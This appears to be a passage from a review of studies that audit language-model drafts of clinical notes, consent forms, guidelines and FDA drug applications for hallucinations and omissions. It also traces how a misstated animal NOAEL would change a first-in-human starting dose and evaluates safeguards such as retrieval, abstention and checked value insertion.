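| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. One told the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan, and another gave a wrong medication dose. If the same share held for all 7,545 drafts, about 400 contained an error this serious before editing.

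The physicians probably missed some errors because they checked the drafts against their memory of the visit, usually a few hours later, rather than against a recording. The count of 41 hallucinations also excludes any that they rated 0 for harm, such as advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave.

In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the scribe's words and left 143 notes unchanged. They weren't necessarily careless, since two thirds of the assessed drafts had no reported problems.

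British doctors report similar experiences. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 general practitioners who use scribes, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. The survey could not measure errors that doctors missed.

Scribes can also make speech recognition errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe at a Dutch-speaking clinic that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", the Dutch for plant care. Nobody is likely to act on that. The clinic also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described their cancer history to a cardiologist. This error is much more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary instruction. Asgari and colleagues gave their model written transcripts, so their error rate doesn't include speech recognition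 errors.

The evidence on numbers is mixed. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found omissions in all of them but no wrong numbers. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested in more detail a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong (2%), including nine dates of birth. It also recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, and an allergy to prawns as no known allergies. These results needn't conflict, because a short test could easily miss a 2% error rate.

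### Model drafts beside physicians' own

Physicians make mistakes too, so some audits compare the model's draft with a physician's document about the same patient.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) audited consent forms drafted by a model in *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*. DeepSeek-V4-pro received the records of 70 rheumatology patients at a Beijing hospital and wrote the text explaining the risks, benefits and alternatives of each patient's treatment. Physicians had already written forms for the same patients. Two other physicians checked every clinical statement against the record, and a third settled disagreements. Most of the hallucinations they found were plausible inferences presented as facts about the patient.

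*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) examined 292 stays at a Dutch university hospital in April 2025. GPT-4o, running inside the hospital's record system, wrote a summary of each stay, which nobody edited. Two clinicians from a group of eight read each GPT-4o summary and its physician-written counterpart without knowing which was which. They scored the summaries from 1 to 5 instead of counting errors, and said whether they would trust them in routine care. An older study, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, used similar scores for the notes that accompany emergency patients to their next doctor.

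| Document | Measure | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent text | Texts with a hallucination | 27.1% | 0% |
| Consent text | Texts with an inaccuracy | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Consent text | Texts with an omission | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Discharge summary | Median completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Discharge summary | Median correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Discharge summary | Summaries that both readers trusted | 85.3% | 95.5% |
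| Emergency handoff note | Mean correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Emergency handoff note | Mean patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

Nineteen of the model's 70 consent texts contained a hallucination, while none of the physicians' 70 did. This is the only statistically significant difference between the two sets, though the physicians' true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The physicians also had the advantage of knowing the patients. The model's texts did better on omissions, but that difference could be due to chance.

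The 27.1% is a share of documents, while the 1.47% in the first audit was a share of sentences. Notes in that audit averaged 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about 35% of the notes (1 − 0.9853²⁹) would contain at least one error.

Three rheumatologists also scored the consent texts for quality. They had the patient's data but didn't know who had written each text. They gave the model's texts a median total of 60 and the physicians' texts 50. On fidelity to the record, both got a median of 4, and the small difference in the physicians' favor wasn't significant. Even specialists' scores from a general reading therefore barely reflected the hallucinations that a line-by-line check found in more than a quarter of the model's texts, so a hospital that relied on such scores could easily choose the system that hallucinates more.

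The scores showed a difference on alternative treatments that the error count mostly did not reflect. The physicians' texts had a median score of 1 and the model's had 5, yet the checkers recorded omissions in only a fifth of the physicians' texts. Those omissions mainly concerned the patient's own risk factors.

A total score can also hide omissions in the discharge summaries, because a summary that leaves out a diagnosis could make up the lost points by being short. The model's summaries were less complete than the physicians' but more concise, so the median totals were the same. Still, at least one reader distrusted 43 of the model's summaries, compared with 13 of the physicians'. Mehri and colleagues also excluded six cases in which the system failed to generate a summary, though such failures would matter in daily use.

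The two studies had opposite results on omissions. This may be because a consent text follows a fixed list of topics, which suits a model, while a discharge summary requires judgment about which events in a long record matter.

Some comparisons favor the models. *Clinical Text Summarization* found that language models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than human experts. Asgari and colleagues also argue that their best results beat human performance. One of their set-ups averaged 0.12 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note, while an earlier study they cite found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But different people counted the errors in the two studies, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than a blinded comparison of documents about the same patients.

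*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports more even results for summaries of simulated primary care records. Clinicians rated the model's summary higher than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases. They found 11 errors in the model's summaries but called only one a hallucination. That summary said a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's blood sugar control was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised it because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done. The drug and the dose change were correct, so a reviewer who checked only those details would have missed the error.

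### Drafts that combine many studies

A treatment guideline, like a drug application, combines results from many studies. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) gave two models with web search the 2021 version of a German guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, and asked them to update it. They checked the drafts against the original studies and the official revision, which came out two months later. OpenAI's o4-mini-high made 62 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 36.

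Knauer and colleagues used "hallucination" only for studies that didn't exist. They found 12, all from o4-mini-high. The same model gave wrong data for real studies in 15 cases, including crediting one trial with another's results. Many other researchers would also call these hallucinations, raising the count from 12 to 27. The wrong data could be the worse problem for a doctor choosing a treatment, because a search will confirm that the study exists.

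The researchers also checked each trial result that the models quoted, such as a median survival time. Gemini got 20 of 23 right, and o4-mini-high got 16 of 26. o4-mini-high got 11 of 13 right in the first half of its draft but only 5 of 13 in the second. If its accuracy were the same in both halves, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 25, so the decline is plausible but far from certain.

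o4-mini-high scored 99.2% when extracting details from one study at a time, but that score was a poor predictor of how well it would combine studies. Knauer and colleagues suggest that models lose focus in long drafts, though they acknowledge other possible explanations.

The researchers also had the two models review 28 recently updated official guidelines. The models found a mistake in the formula for a leukemia risk score that could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk. The experts who wrote and reviewed that guideline had missed it.

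Turning a small dataset into text should be easier than combining studies. In *Data-Driven Virtual Reality Environment Recommendation for Long-Term Care Residents*, Reyes-Consuelo, Kiss and Voisin (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write 60 reports on virtual reality sessions for care-home residents with dementia. A program compared the numbers in the reports with the session data, and a second model graded the writing, so this wasn't an expert audit. On average, 95.4% of the numbers in a report matched the data.

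The figure was 98.5% in reports for staff but 92.3% in reports for families, which also left out more of the key evidence. The family reports used simpler language, so some of the mismatches may be rounded values. All 60 reports passed the automated safety checks, but these covered only length and forbidden medical terms, so a report with the wrong heart rate would have passed.

### Few readers, who often disagree

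Most of these audits had few reviewers for each document. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors, but only two read each note, and all 450 notes came from the same 25 consultations. At Davis, only the physician who had seen the patient rated each draft, so the ratings do not show whether another physician would have agreed.

Experts disagree particularly about hallucinations. In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, Rubinstein, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarize the evidence for six treatments, and two blood cancer specialists rated the 24 summaries. The specialists' agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for accuracy but only 0.36 for the extent of hallucination, though they agreed that Claude 3.5's summaries had none. The models had no source documents, so each specialist had to rely partly on their own knowledge of the literature.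 But clinicians in the VeriFact study also disagreed about unsupported claims, even though they had the patient's notes.

Severity is at least as subjective, and an average can hide the most harmful errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* concluded that errors had a low potential for harm on average. The Davis ratings were also mostly low, yet one draft in 19 had an error that could have caused serious harm.

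Audits also lag behind model releases. The Davis physicians used their scribe in the summer of 2024, but the results came out in April 2026. GPT-4, GPT-4o and o4-mini-high all have successors that probably make fewer errors. The consent study is the best evidence that the problem hasn't gone away, because Xie and colleagues finished testing DeepSeek-V4-pro in June 2026 and found hallucinations in more than a quarter of its texts.

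## Expert audits of regulatory drafts, and what one wrong value changes

A summary in a drug application condenses far more material than a clinical note does, so an auditor must check it against many more pages. Eser and colleagues, who tested the drafting system AutoIND for Takeda and Weave, knew of no earlier systematic evaluation of language models for drafting INDs.

### How the AutoIND test worked

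Takeda had already submitted INDs for the two drugs in the test, one in June 2021 and one in January 2024, and FDA had cleared them. Software extracted the text from the study report PDFs and sorted it by section, and an October 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries. A regulatory writer and an engineer had refined the prompts on five reports from each application and left those reports out of the scoring. But the remaining reports concerned the same two drugs, so the prompts may have worked better on them than they would on reports on a new drug.

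AutoIND's drafting times of 3.7 and 2.6 hours were measured, but the 100 hours for each application by hand is an estimate based on the experience of Takeda's writers. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, which means little with only two timed applications and an estimated benchmark. It also reports that output rose from 0.2 to 12.1 pages an hour, but wordier drafts raise that figure, and AutoIND's drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones.

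The study didn't measure how long corrections took. If correcting an AutoIND draft takes about 96 hours longer than correcting a person's first draft, using AutoIND saves no time.

### What the scores measure

One regulatory writer with at least six years' experience scored the drafts in seven categories, each with several criteria. The writer gave each criterion 0 if the quality was absent, 1 if poor, 2 if acceptable and 3 if it fully met regulators' expectations. Eser and colleagues converted the totals to percentages of the maximum. The table gives the overall scores and some of the category scores. Pharmacokinetics is the study of how the body absorbs, distributes and eliminates a drug.

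| Score | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 69.58% | 77.85% |
| Correctness, in every section | Above 89% | Above 89% |
| Completeness, pharmacokinetics | 61% | 76% |
| Completeness, toxicology | 32% | 59% |
| Conciseness, pharmacokinetics | 30% | 66% |
| Emphasis, toxicology | 6.7% | 37% |

A draft rated merely acceptable on every criterion would score 67%, and the first drug's summaries scored barely above that overall. According to the paper, the overall scores mean that 10–25% of the content needed revision, but the scores don't measure that. Its list of typical repairs gives much higher figures, with 60–70% of cases needing reordering and 70–80% needing cuts.

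A correctness score above 89% means an average mark of about 2.7 out of 3, not that fewer than 11% of the values were wrong. The same mark could correspond to very different error rates, depending on how strict the assessor was. Eser and colleagues give examples of wrong values but don't count them, so their results can't be used to predict how many errors a 300-value document would contain.

The toxicology sections, which matter most for safety, scored lowest for completeness and emphasis. Their emphasis score of 6.7% is equivalent to a mark of 1 on one criterion in five and 0 on the rest. The drafts described methods at length, including recipes for buffer solutions, but sometimes wrote "at higher doses" where a reader needed the actual dose.

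A text can be highly accurate but incomplete. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues, 2025), a set of reporting guidelines for health economics, gives the example of a meta-analysis that describes its studies accurately but leaves out a pivotal trial.

Because only one person scored the drafts, the study can't show whether another expert would have agreed. Takeda and Weave funded the study, and most of its authors own shares in one company or the other. The author credited with the expert analysis is a consultant who owns shares in neither. Despite these interests, the paper describes the drafts' faults in detail, and its own results are the best evidence against its most reassuring claim.

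### Classifying AutoIND's errors

The table classifies the main errors under Huang and colleagues' scheme and the older division.

| Error in the drafts | Type in the survey | Older division | Effect on the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset at 11 hours instead of 7 | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic | Mis-stated value |
| "Increased" instead of "decreased" | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic | Mis-stated value |
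| Latency confused with duration | Context inconsistency | Intrinsic | Mis-stated value, if a number was attached |
| Dose-response relationship where none existed | Context inconsistency or overclaim | Depends on the report's wording | False conclusion |
| NOAEL for an in vitro study | Factual contradiction or context inconsistency | Extrinsic | Fabricated value |
| Adverse effects where the report had none | Context inconsistency | Depends on the report's wording | Fabricated finding |
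| Number of animals per group missing | No class | Not a hallucination | Omission |
| Dose-formulation analysis missing | No class | Not a hallucination | Omission |

Whether two of the errors are intrinsic or extrinsic depends on the report's wording. Describing adverse effects is an intrinsic error if the report states that there were none, and an extrinsic one if the report doesn't mention them.

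A NOAEL for an in vitro study is easier to catch than most other fabricated values, because a reviewer who knows what a NOAEL is can reject it without searching the source.

Some errors are harder to classify. The drafts called one compound both a "GIPR agonist" and a "GIP receptor analogue". Eser and colleagues treat this as inconsistent terminology, but the second name could also mislead. An agonist activates a receptor, whereas "receptor analogue", read literally, means something that resembles the receptor.

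### The claim of no critical errors

Eser and colleagues report that the drafts had no critical regulatory errors, which they had defined in advance as misrepresentations or omissions likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, efficacy or compliance. Their two examples were an incorrectly attributed NOAEL and the omission of the dose-formulation analysis required under good laboratory practice, the quality rules for safety studies. But in their results, the drafts attributed NOAELs to in vitro studies and left out the dose-formulation analysis in every case.

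That analysis checks whether the preparation given to the animals contained the intended amount of drug. If the preparations in the rat study had been at half strength, the rats in the 15 mg/kg group would have received only 7.5 mg/kg, and a NOAEL of 15 mg/kg would be twice the dose the study had shown to be harmless.

By Eser and colleagues' own definition, the drafts contained at least two kinds of critical error, although they reported none. They could reply that neither error was likely to mislead a regulator, since a toxicologist would recognize a NOAEL for a cell culture as a mistake and FDA would also have the full study reports. But they chose these examples themselves and don't reconcile them with their claim. They also conclude that omissions made the drafts unsuitable for submission, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of critical errors.

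The dose-formulation analysis was missing in every case, which suggests a systematic cause. A model that left things out at random would probably have included the analysis at least once, so the prompt or template may have lacked an instruction to include it. If so, adding one line to the template might fix the problem, while a newer model with the same template might still omit the analysis.

### Other tests of drug-trial documents

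Eser and colleagues expect the same workflow to suit marketing applications, safety reports and protocol amendments, but they didn't test it on any of these. Safety narratives, which describe what happened to individual trial patients who had serious adverse events, would be a demanding test because the causes have to be right as well as the doses and dates.

In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested more drafts but scored them with a classifier instead of experts. Three models each summarized 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers, producing 1,800 summaries. The classifier estimated how well each summary agreed with its source. Giving the models related information from a medical research database raised the average faithfulness score by 0.013. The improvement was statistically significant, but with so many summaries, even a small change can be. The score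 also doesn't show whether a summary gives a wrong dose or is just clumsily paraphrased, which an expert could tell.

Trial sponsors also have to draft consent forms. In *InformGen* (2025), forms drafted by a specialized system with human intervention were over 90% accurate, compared with 57–82% for GPT-4o on its own. Because of the human intervention, the improvement can't be attributed to the system alone.

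### From a rat's dose to a person's first dose

None of these audits traced the effect of a wrong value on later decisions. For a NOAEL, that effect is easy to calculate, because one of its main uses is to set the first dose that people receive.

FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) recommends a method for trials in healthy adults. It isn't binding, but FDA still lists it as final guidance. The method starts from the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL) in each species tested and converts it to a human equivalent dose. By default, the sponsor takes the lowest of these doses and divides it by a safety factor, normally 10. The result is the highest recommended starting dose, and a sponsor can choose a lower one.

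The conversion assumes that a drug is about equally toxic to different species at the same dose per square metre of body surface. Each species has a factor, kₘ, that converts a dose per kilogram into a dose per square metre. The factor is 6 for rats and 37 for a 60 kg person, so

starting dose (mg/kg) = NOAEL × (6 / 37) / 10

In the invented rat study, the NOAEL was 15 mg/kg a day, and the top dose of 50 mg/kg damaged the rats' livers. The table shows the calculation with the correct NOAEL and with the top dose in its place.

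| Step | NOAEL of 15 mg/kg | Mis-stated as 50 mg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 6 | 90 mg/m² | 300 mg/m² |
| Divide by 37 | 2.43 mg/kg | 8.11 mg/kg |
| Divide by the safety factor of 10 | 0.243 mg/kg | 0.811 mg/kg |
| Multiply by 60 kg | 14.6 mg | 48.6 mg |

The first volunteer would get about 49 mg instead of 15 mg. That wouldn't necessarily hurt them, because the human equivalent of the true NOAEL is 146 mg for a 60 kg person. But the mistake reduces the safety factor from 10 to 3. The factor exists because people may be more sensitive to a drug than animals, absorb it differently or have symptoms that animal studies can't easily detect, such as headaches. If people were five times as sensitive to this drug as the conversion assumes, the equivalent dose would be about 29 mg, which is above the correct starting dose but well below the mistaken one.

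In this study, 50 mg/kg is the lowest observed adverse effect level (LOAEL), the lowest dose tested that caused harm. The guidance warns against this mistake of confusing the LOAEL with the NOAEL, abbreviations that differ by only one letter.

Other errors in the summary would have different effects. The next table shows these effects, assuming that someone calculates the dose from the summary and makes no further mistakes.

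| Error in the summary | Starting dose for a 60 kg person |
|---|---|
| None | 14.6 mg |
| Onset at 11 hours instead of 7 | 14.6 mg |
| NOAEL given as 5 mg/kg | 4.9 mg |
| NOAEL given as 15 micrograms/kg | 0.015 mg |
| Rats described as mice | 7.3 mg |
| Rats described as dogs | 48.6 mg |

A starting dose that is too low is safer, but the trial may take longer to reach a useful dose. Describing the rats as dogs has the same effect as giving the NOAEL as 50 instead of 15, because the factor is 20 for dogs and 6 for rats, and 15 × 20 equals 50 × 6. A check that compared only the doses with the source would miss the wrong species.

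For proteins heavier than 100,000 daltons that are given into a blood vessel, the guidance recommends scaling doses by body weight instead of surface area. The starting dose in this example would be 90 mg with the correct NOAEL and 300 mg with the mistaken one. Both AutoIND drugs were large molecules, so the right method would depend on each one's size and how patients received it. Under either method, the starting dose is proportional to the NOAEL, so a threefold error in the NOAEL causes a threefold error in the dose.

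Leaving out a detail or reversing the direction of a result can also change the dose. The guidance recommends considering a larger safety factor when the harm to animals was irreversible. If irreversible liver damage would have justified a factor of 20, the starting dose would be 7.3 mg. Someone whose summary left out the irreversibility might keep the usual factor of 10 and set a dose twice as high, even with the correct NOAEL. The guidance also counts raised liver enzymes among the signs that can determine a NOAEL, so a draft that reported a rise as a fall could make a harmful dose look harmless.

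### Which reviews would catch the error

A wrong NOAEL in a draft would have to get past several people before it affected a volunteer. The simplest safeguard is for whoever calculates the starting dose to work from the toxicology report instead of the summary. They would then use the report's value of 15 even if the draft had a different number, and might notice the difference.

A careful reader could also catch the error from the draft alone if it gave the NOAEL as 50 mg/kg and reported liver damage at that dose. But if the draft omitted the damage, or said only that it occurred "at higher doses", it would contain no contradiction to notice. AutoIND's drafts had omissions and vague wording of this kind, which are faults in themselves and could also hide a wrong value.

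Results from a second species can limit the effect, because the method normally uses the species with the lowest human equivalent dose. If the NOAEL in dogs were 5 mg/kg, the starting dose would be 16 mg, based on the dog results, and the false rat value of 50 mg/kg would hardly matter. If the NOAEL in dogs were 30 mg/kg, the starting dose would still be based on the rat value and would be 49 mg. For some biological drugs, only one species may be relevant to people, which removes this safeguard.

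The guidance also suggests comparing the starting dose with the dose at which the drug begins to work in animals. If this drug took effect in rats at 3 mg/kg, the human equivalent would be about 29 mg. The correct first dose of 15 mg is below that, but a proposed first dose of 49 mg would be above it, which would give the sponsor a reason to recheck it.

FDA then reviews the application before the trial starts. For example, FDA received the IND for the drug imetelstat on April 8, 2005, and deemed it safe to proceed on May 11. FDA's reviewers have the animal data and can work out the NOAEL themselves, so they would probably catch a stated NOAEL of 50 when the data showed liver damage at that dose.

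These reviews make it unlikely that this error would affect a volunteer. They would protect much less against errors that don't conflict with other information, and they work best when each reviewer checks the original data. If the summary, the trial protocol and the dose calculation all took the wrong NOAEL from the same draft, comparing them would not reveal the error.

### Numerical errors in documents written by people

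Regulatory documents had numerical errors long before language models could draft them. Lu and colleagues, who built the PROVE checking system, cite five lists of corrections to briefing documents from 2023 and 2024. The FDA and drug companies prepare these documents for the outside experts who advise the agency on cancer drugs. The corrections don't attribute any of the errors to AI.

FDA (2024) listed 19 corrections to a document for a March 2024 meeting about Carvykti, a cell therapy for blood cancer. One table reported that 6 patients (3.2%) still had a severe shortage of certain white blood cells after 30 days, when the correct figure was 55 (29.3%). In another table, the row for one blood test contained the four values from the row below, an error a language model might also make when reading a table. The document also named the wrong cell therapy in one place, ide-cel instead of cilta-cel.

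The corrections also seem to contain an error. They list 10 patients (10.6%) with encephalopathy, a brain disorder, but 10 of the 188 patients in that group would be 5.3%, and 10.6% would be 20 patients.

The briefing document for imetelstat, which treats anemia in patients with certain bone marrow disorders, gave the difference between drug and placebo in rates of severe falls in one type of white blood cell as 6.4 percentage points. FDA (2024) corrected the misplaced decimal point, changing the figure to 64. The document also gave the wrong confidence interval for the share of placebo patients who went 24 weeks without a transfusion, which made the placebo look far more effective than it was.

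Some errors came from the data or the definitions. Amgen (2023) found a discrepancy in the data on when patients' cancers had progressed and corrected a hazard ratio for its lung cancer drug sotorasib. This ratio compares death rates between two groups. According to corrections published by FDA (2024), AstraZeneca's briefing document on durvalumab, another lung cancer drug, had listed the same two deaths in two overlapping treatment periods. Both companies reported that their conclusions were unaffected.

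Lu and colleagues also cite a manufacturer's corrections to its document on eflornithine, a drug for a childhood cancer. FDA (2023) corrected its own document for that meeting, including the time limit for enrolling patients.

The table shows which of these errors a program could find by recalculating figures.

| Item | Printed | Corrected | Would recalculation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients from Asia (Carvykti) | 529 (12%) | 52 (12%) | Yes, since 529 would imply a trial of about 4,400 people |
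| Severe white blood cell shortage (Carvykti) | 6 (3.2%) | 55 (29.3%) | No, since 6 of 188 patients is 3.2% |
| Difference from placebo (imetelstat) | 6.4 points | 64 points | Yes, by subtracting one group's rate from the other's |
| Hazard ratio for death (sotorasib) | 0.920 | 0.889 | Only with the corrected patient data |
| Time limit for enrolment (eflornithine) | Day 100 | Day 200 | No, this requires the study's rules |

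The figure of 6 patients is the most worrying error because it matches the percentage, and both understate the problem ninefold. A reviewer would have needed the patient data to find the mistake.

These lists can't show whether people make more or fewer errors than a model, because they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and don't give the number of values in each document. Eser and colleagues could have compared the two directly in the AutoIND study, since Takeda already had human-written summaries for the same two drugs. But they report no scores for those summaries, so their results don't show whether AutoIND's drafts had more wrong values than the human-written ones.

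## Experiments on preventing errors and on human review

An audit of finished drafts, like the AutoIND one, shows what went wrong but not what would have prevented it. Researchers have to compare the same task with and without a safeguard to learn whether the safeguard prevents errors. They have tested several, including fetching documents, telling the model to leave gaps, correcting drafts automatically and having people review them.

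### Two ways retrieval can fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can fail because the software fetches the wrong passage or because the model misuses the right one. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls these retrieval failure and generation failure. In the rat study, fetching a page on how the laboratory housed the animals would be a retrieval failure. Fetching the line that gives the NOAEL as 15 mg/kg and then writing 50 would be a generation failure. The paper found that better retrieval didn't always improve the answers. Fetching more passages makes the right one more likely to be included, but it also adds wrong ones that the model might use.

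Retrieval can still greatly reduce errors. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, asked 1,000 short factual questions three times each. GPT-5.4 got about 55% wrong from memory, while three commercial RAG products got 2–3% wrong. This was an easy test of retrieval because the researchers had collected one web page for each question. A folder of toxicology reports with dozens of similar tables would be harder to search.

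Results in law are less impressive. *SoK* (2026), a review of RAG systems, cites a study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates up to 33%. In *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), the average hallucination rate was 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% for GPT-5.2. A better retriever greatly reduced retrieval errors, so generation errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

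In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each failure is. They split 1,500 medical questions into 11,007 smaller ones and tested three older models. They report that the models overrode relevant evidence in 28.4% of cases and that retrieval found nothing relevant in 7.0%. They conclude that misuse of evidence is the main problem.

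Their figures don't establish this. All three models used the same retriever, so retrieval failures should have been about equally common for each. Yet the reported rate was 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and at most 0.2% for the other two. A case also counted as "overridden" if the model failed using the passages alone but succeeded when it could use its memory. That could easily happen when the passages didn't contain the answer.

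### Telling a model to leave gaps

For 18 of Do Rosario and colleagues' questions, the web page they had collected did not contain the answer. They kept these questions to test abstention, since a system that relies on its documents should decline to answer them. The table gives the results, with the second and last columns calculated from the published rates.

| System | Wrong answers, all questions | Answered without support in the documents | Declined although the documents had the answer |
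|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9% | 12 of 54 | About 2% |
| Google (Gemini) | 3.0% | 53 of 54 | About 0.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 2.3% | 9 of 54 | About 10% |

OpenAI's and Google's products received the same instruction to rely on the documents and decline questions the documents didn't answer. OpenAI's product declined 42 of 54 times, and Google's declined once. CustomGPT.ai's product declined most often, even though it never received the instruction because its platform doesn't accept one with each request. The same instruction can evidently have very different effects in different products, so a drafter should test it with questions the documents don't answer before relying on it.

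Of the 53 unsupported answers from Google's product, 33 were correct and 20 were ordinary fabrications. The 33 correct answers would count in the product's favor on a standard accuracy test, but in a draft they would appear to come from the documents even though they didn't.

A system that abstains more often doesn't necessarily abstain at the right times. CustomGPT.ai's product left about five times as many unnecessary gaps as OpenAI's, but the two products' rates of unsupported answers were too close to tell apart. In earlier trial runs, a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures were refusals to answer when the answer was in the passages it had fetched. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes these unflattering results more credible.

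Elchafei and colleagues also tested a strict instruction to use only the retrieved evidence against a looser one that let models use their memory too. For factual questions, the table gives the average overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and memory | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.222 | 0.376 | 0.337 |
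| GPT-4o mini | 0.185 | 0.232 | 0.186 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.291 | 0.351 | 0.309 |

All three models scored lower with the strict instruction than with no documents, by margins from slight to large. But this measure gives a refusal zero, the same as a completely wrong answer, so it can't show whether the strict instruction prevented errors. It does show that the instruction made the answers less complete. Both studies varied the prompt or the product, so they also don't show how well training a model to abstain would work.

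A drafting system can also ask the user for the missing fact. *In With the Old* (2026) tested this on legal documents and found that models could spot missing facts, get them from the user and correct the text. However, the models were sometimes "over-enthusiastic" and followed their own idea of what such a document should look like instead of the instructions. This is a particular risk when a template calls for a NOAEL, because toxicology summaries typically include one.

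### Checking a draft and rewriting it

Some systems let the model write first, then check its claims against documents and rewrite the ones that fail. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested this on 160 questions about European heart guidelines. GPT-5.4 answered from memory, a smaller model checked each claim against passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the rejected claims up to three times. Four retrieval set-ups, each run three times, produced 1,920 answers.

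The researchers examined all 606 claims that the checker rejected at first and found that only 284 were real hallucinations. Grouping repeats left 59 distinct errors, 25 of which were wrong numbers such as thresholds or doses.

They report that 32 final answers (1.7%) contained genuine errors, and that the system reduced hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude". That estimate compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Comparing claims with claims gives a drop from 284 to 49, a factor of nearly six.

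The correction step introduced 17 of those 49 errors. When the checker wrongly rejects a true claim, the rewriting model has to change it, and may make it false or weaken it until it passes the check. A weakened claim is less likely to be false but also less useful. In a drug application, weakening could replace an exact dose with a vague one.

The 49 also include only claims the checker still rejected at the end. A doctor who couldn't see the checker's verdicts reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five wrong. Two of the five gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 450 of all the accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. Since the system rewrites only rejected claims, most of these errors probably remained. That would be nearly one error for every four answers, so the 1.7% is almost certainly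 far too low.

### InformGen and checked tables

In a structured document, people can check the important facts before the model drafts the text. *InformGen* takes this approach with the consent forms that people read before joining a clinical trial. It extracts two tables from the trial's protocol, one of what happens at each visit and one of the risks of each procedure. A person can check the tables against the protocol and correct them. The model then drafts the form from the tables and other relevant passages, with links to the source.

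The InformGen team built a benchmark from the protocols and consent forms of 900 trials, mostly in cancer. The comparison mentioned earlier between InformGen with human intervention (over 90% accurate) and GPT-4o (57–82%) covers only 20 trials. The paper calls the baseline "vanilla" GPT-4o, but that model was given retrieval and general guidance on drafting each section. The paper gives InformGen's accuracy as up to 90% in one place and 80–95% in another, so "over 90%" probably describes the sections InformGen drafted more accurately.

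InformGen was also tested without human help. Across the 900 trials, GPT-4o judged that it got more than 85% of the key facts right in the sections on procedures and risks, beating the baseline by about 30 percentage points for procedures and 10 for risks. When people graded 100 of the trials, InformGen scored 75% on procedures and the baseline scored 30%. The automatic version did little better than the baseline on how long participants would be in the study, but that section improved substantially when people corrected the tables.

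The accuracy score is the share of key facts from a human-written form, up to five per section, that the draft reproduces correctly. Omissions and misstated values lower the score, but a draft could add an invented risk without losing a point. The study didn't measure how long people spent correcting the tables. Still, correcting a table seems a good use of a reviewer's time, because the same table can serve every version of the form for that trial.

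### Letting a program insert the values

InformGen's model writes out the numbers itself. In another approach, the model receives a table of named values and writes a sentence such as "The NOAEL was {noael} mg/kg a day", and an ordinary program then replaces {noael} with the value from the table, 15. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of this approach SymGen.

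The table shows which of the errors discussed earlier this method could prevent, judging from how it works and assuming the table of values is correct.

| Error | Would insertion prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Onset of 7 hours becomes 11 | Yes, if the model names the right field |
| NOAEL given as 50, the top dose | Only if the model doesn't name the top-dose field by mistake |
| "Increased" instead of "decreased" | No, unless the program also supplies the direction |
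| NOAEL for an in vitro study | Yes, because the table has no value to insert |
| Number of animals per group missing | No, but the program could list required fields that the draft never used |

These protections work only if the model can't type numbers directly. A program could enforce this by rejecting any draft that contains numbers, whether as digits or words, outside the inserted fields.

In SymGen's test on 20 summaries of basketball games, 99.77% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.52% of GPT-4's pointed to the right field. At those rates, a document with 300 values would have about one wrong reference. Searching finished text for matching numbers and linking each one to a field was right less than half the time, because the same number often appeared in several places. The links are therefore much more accurate when the model creates them as it writes.

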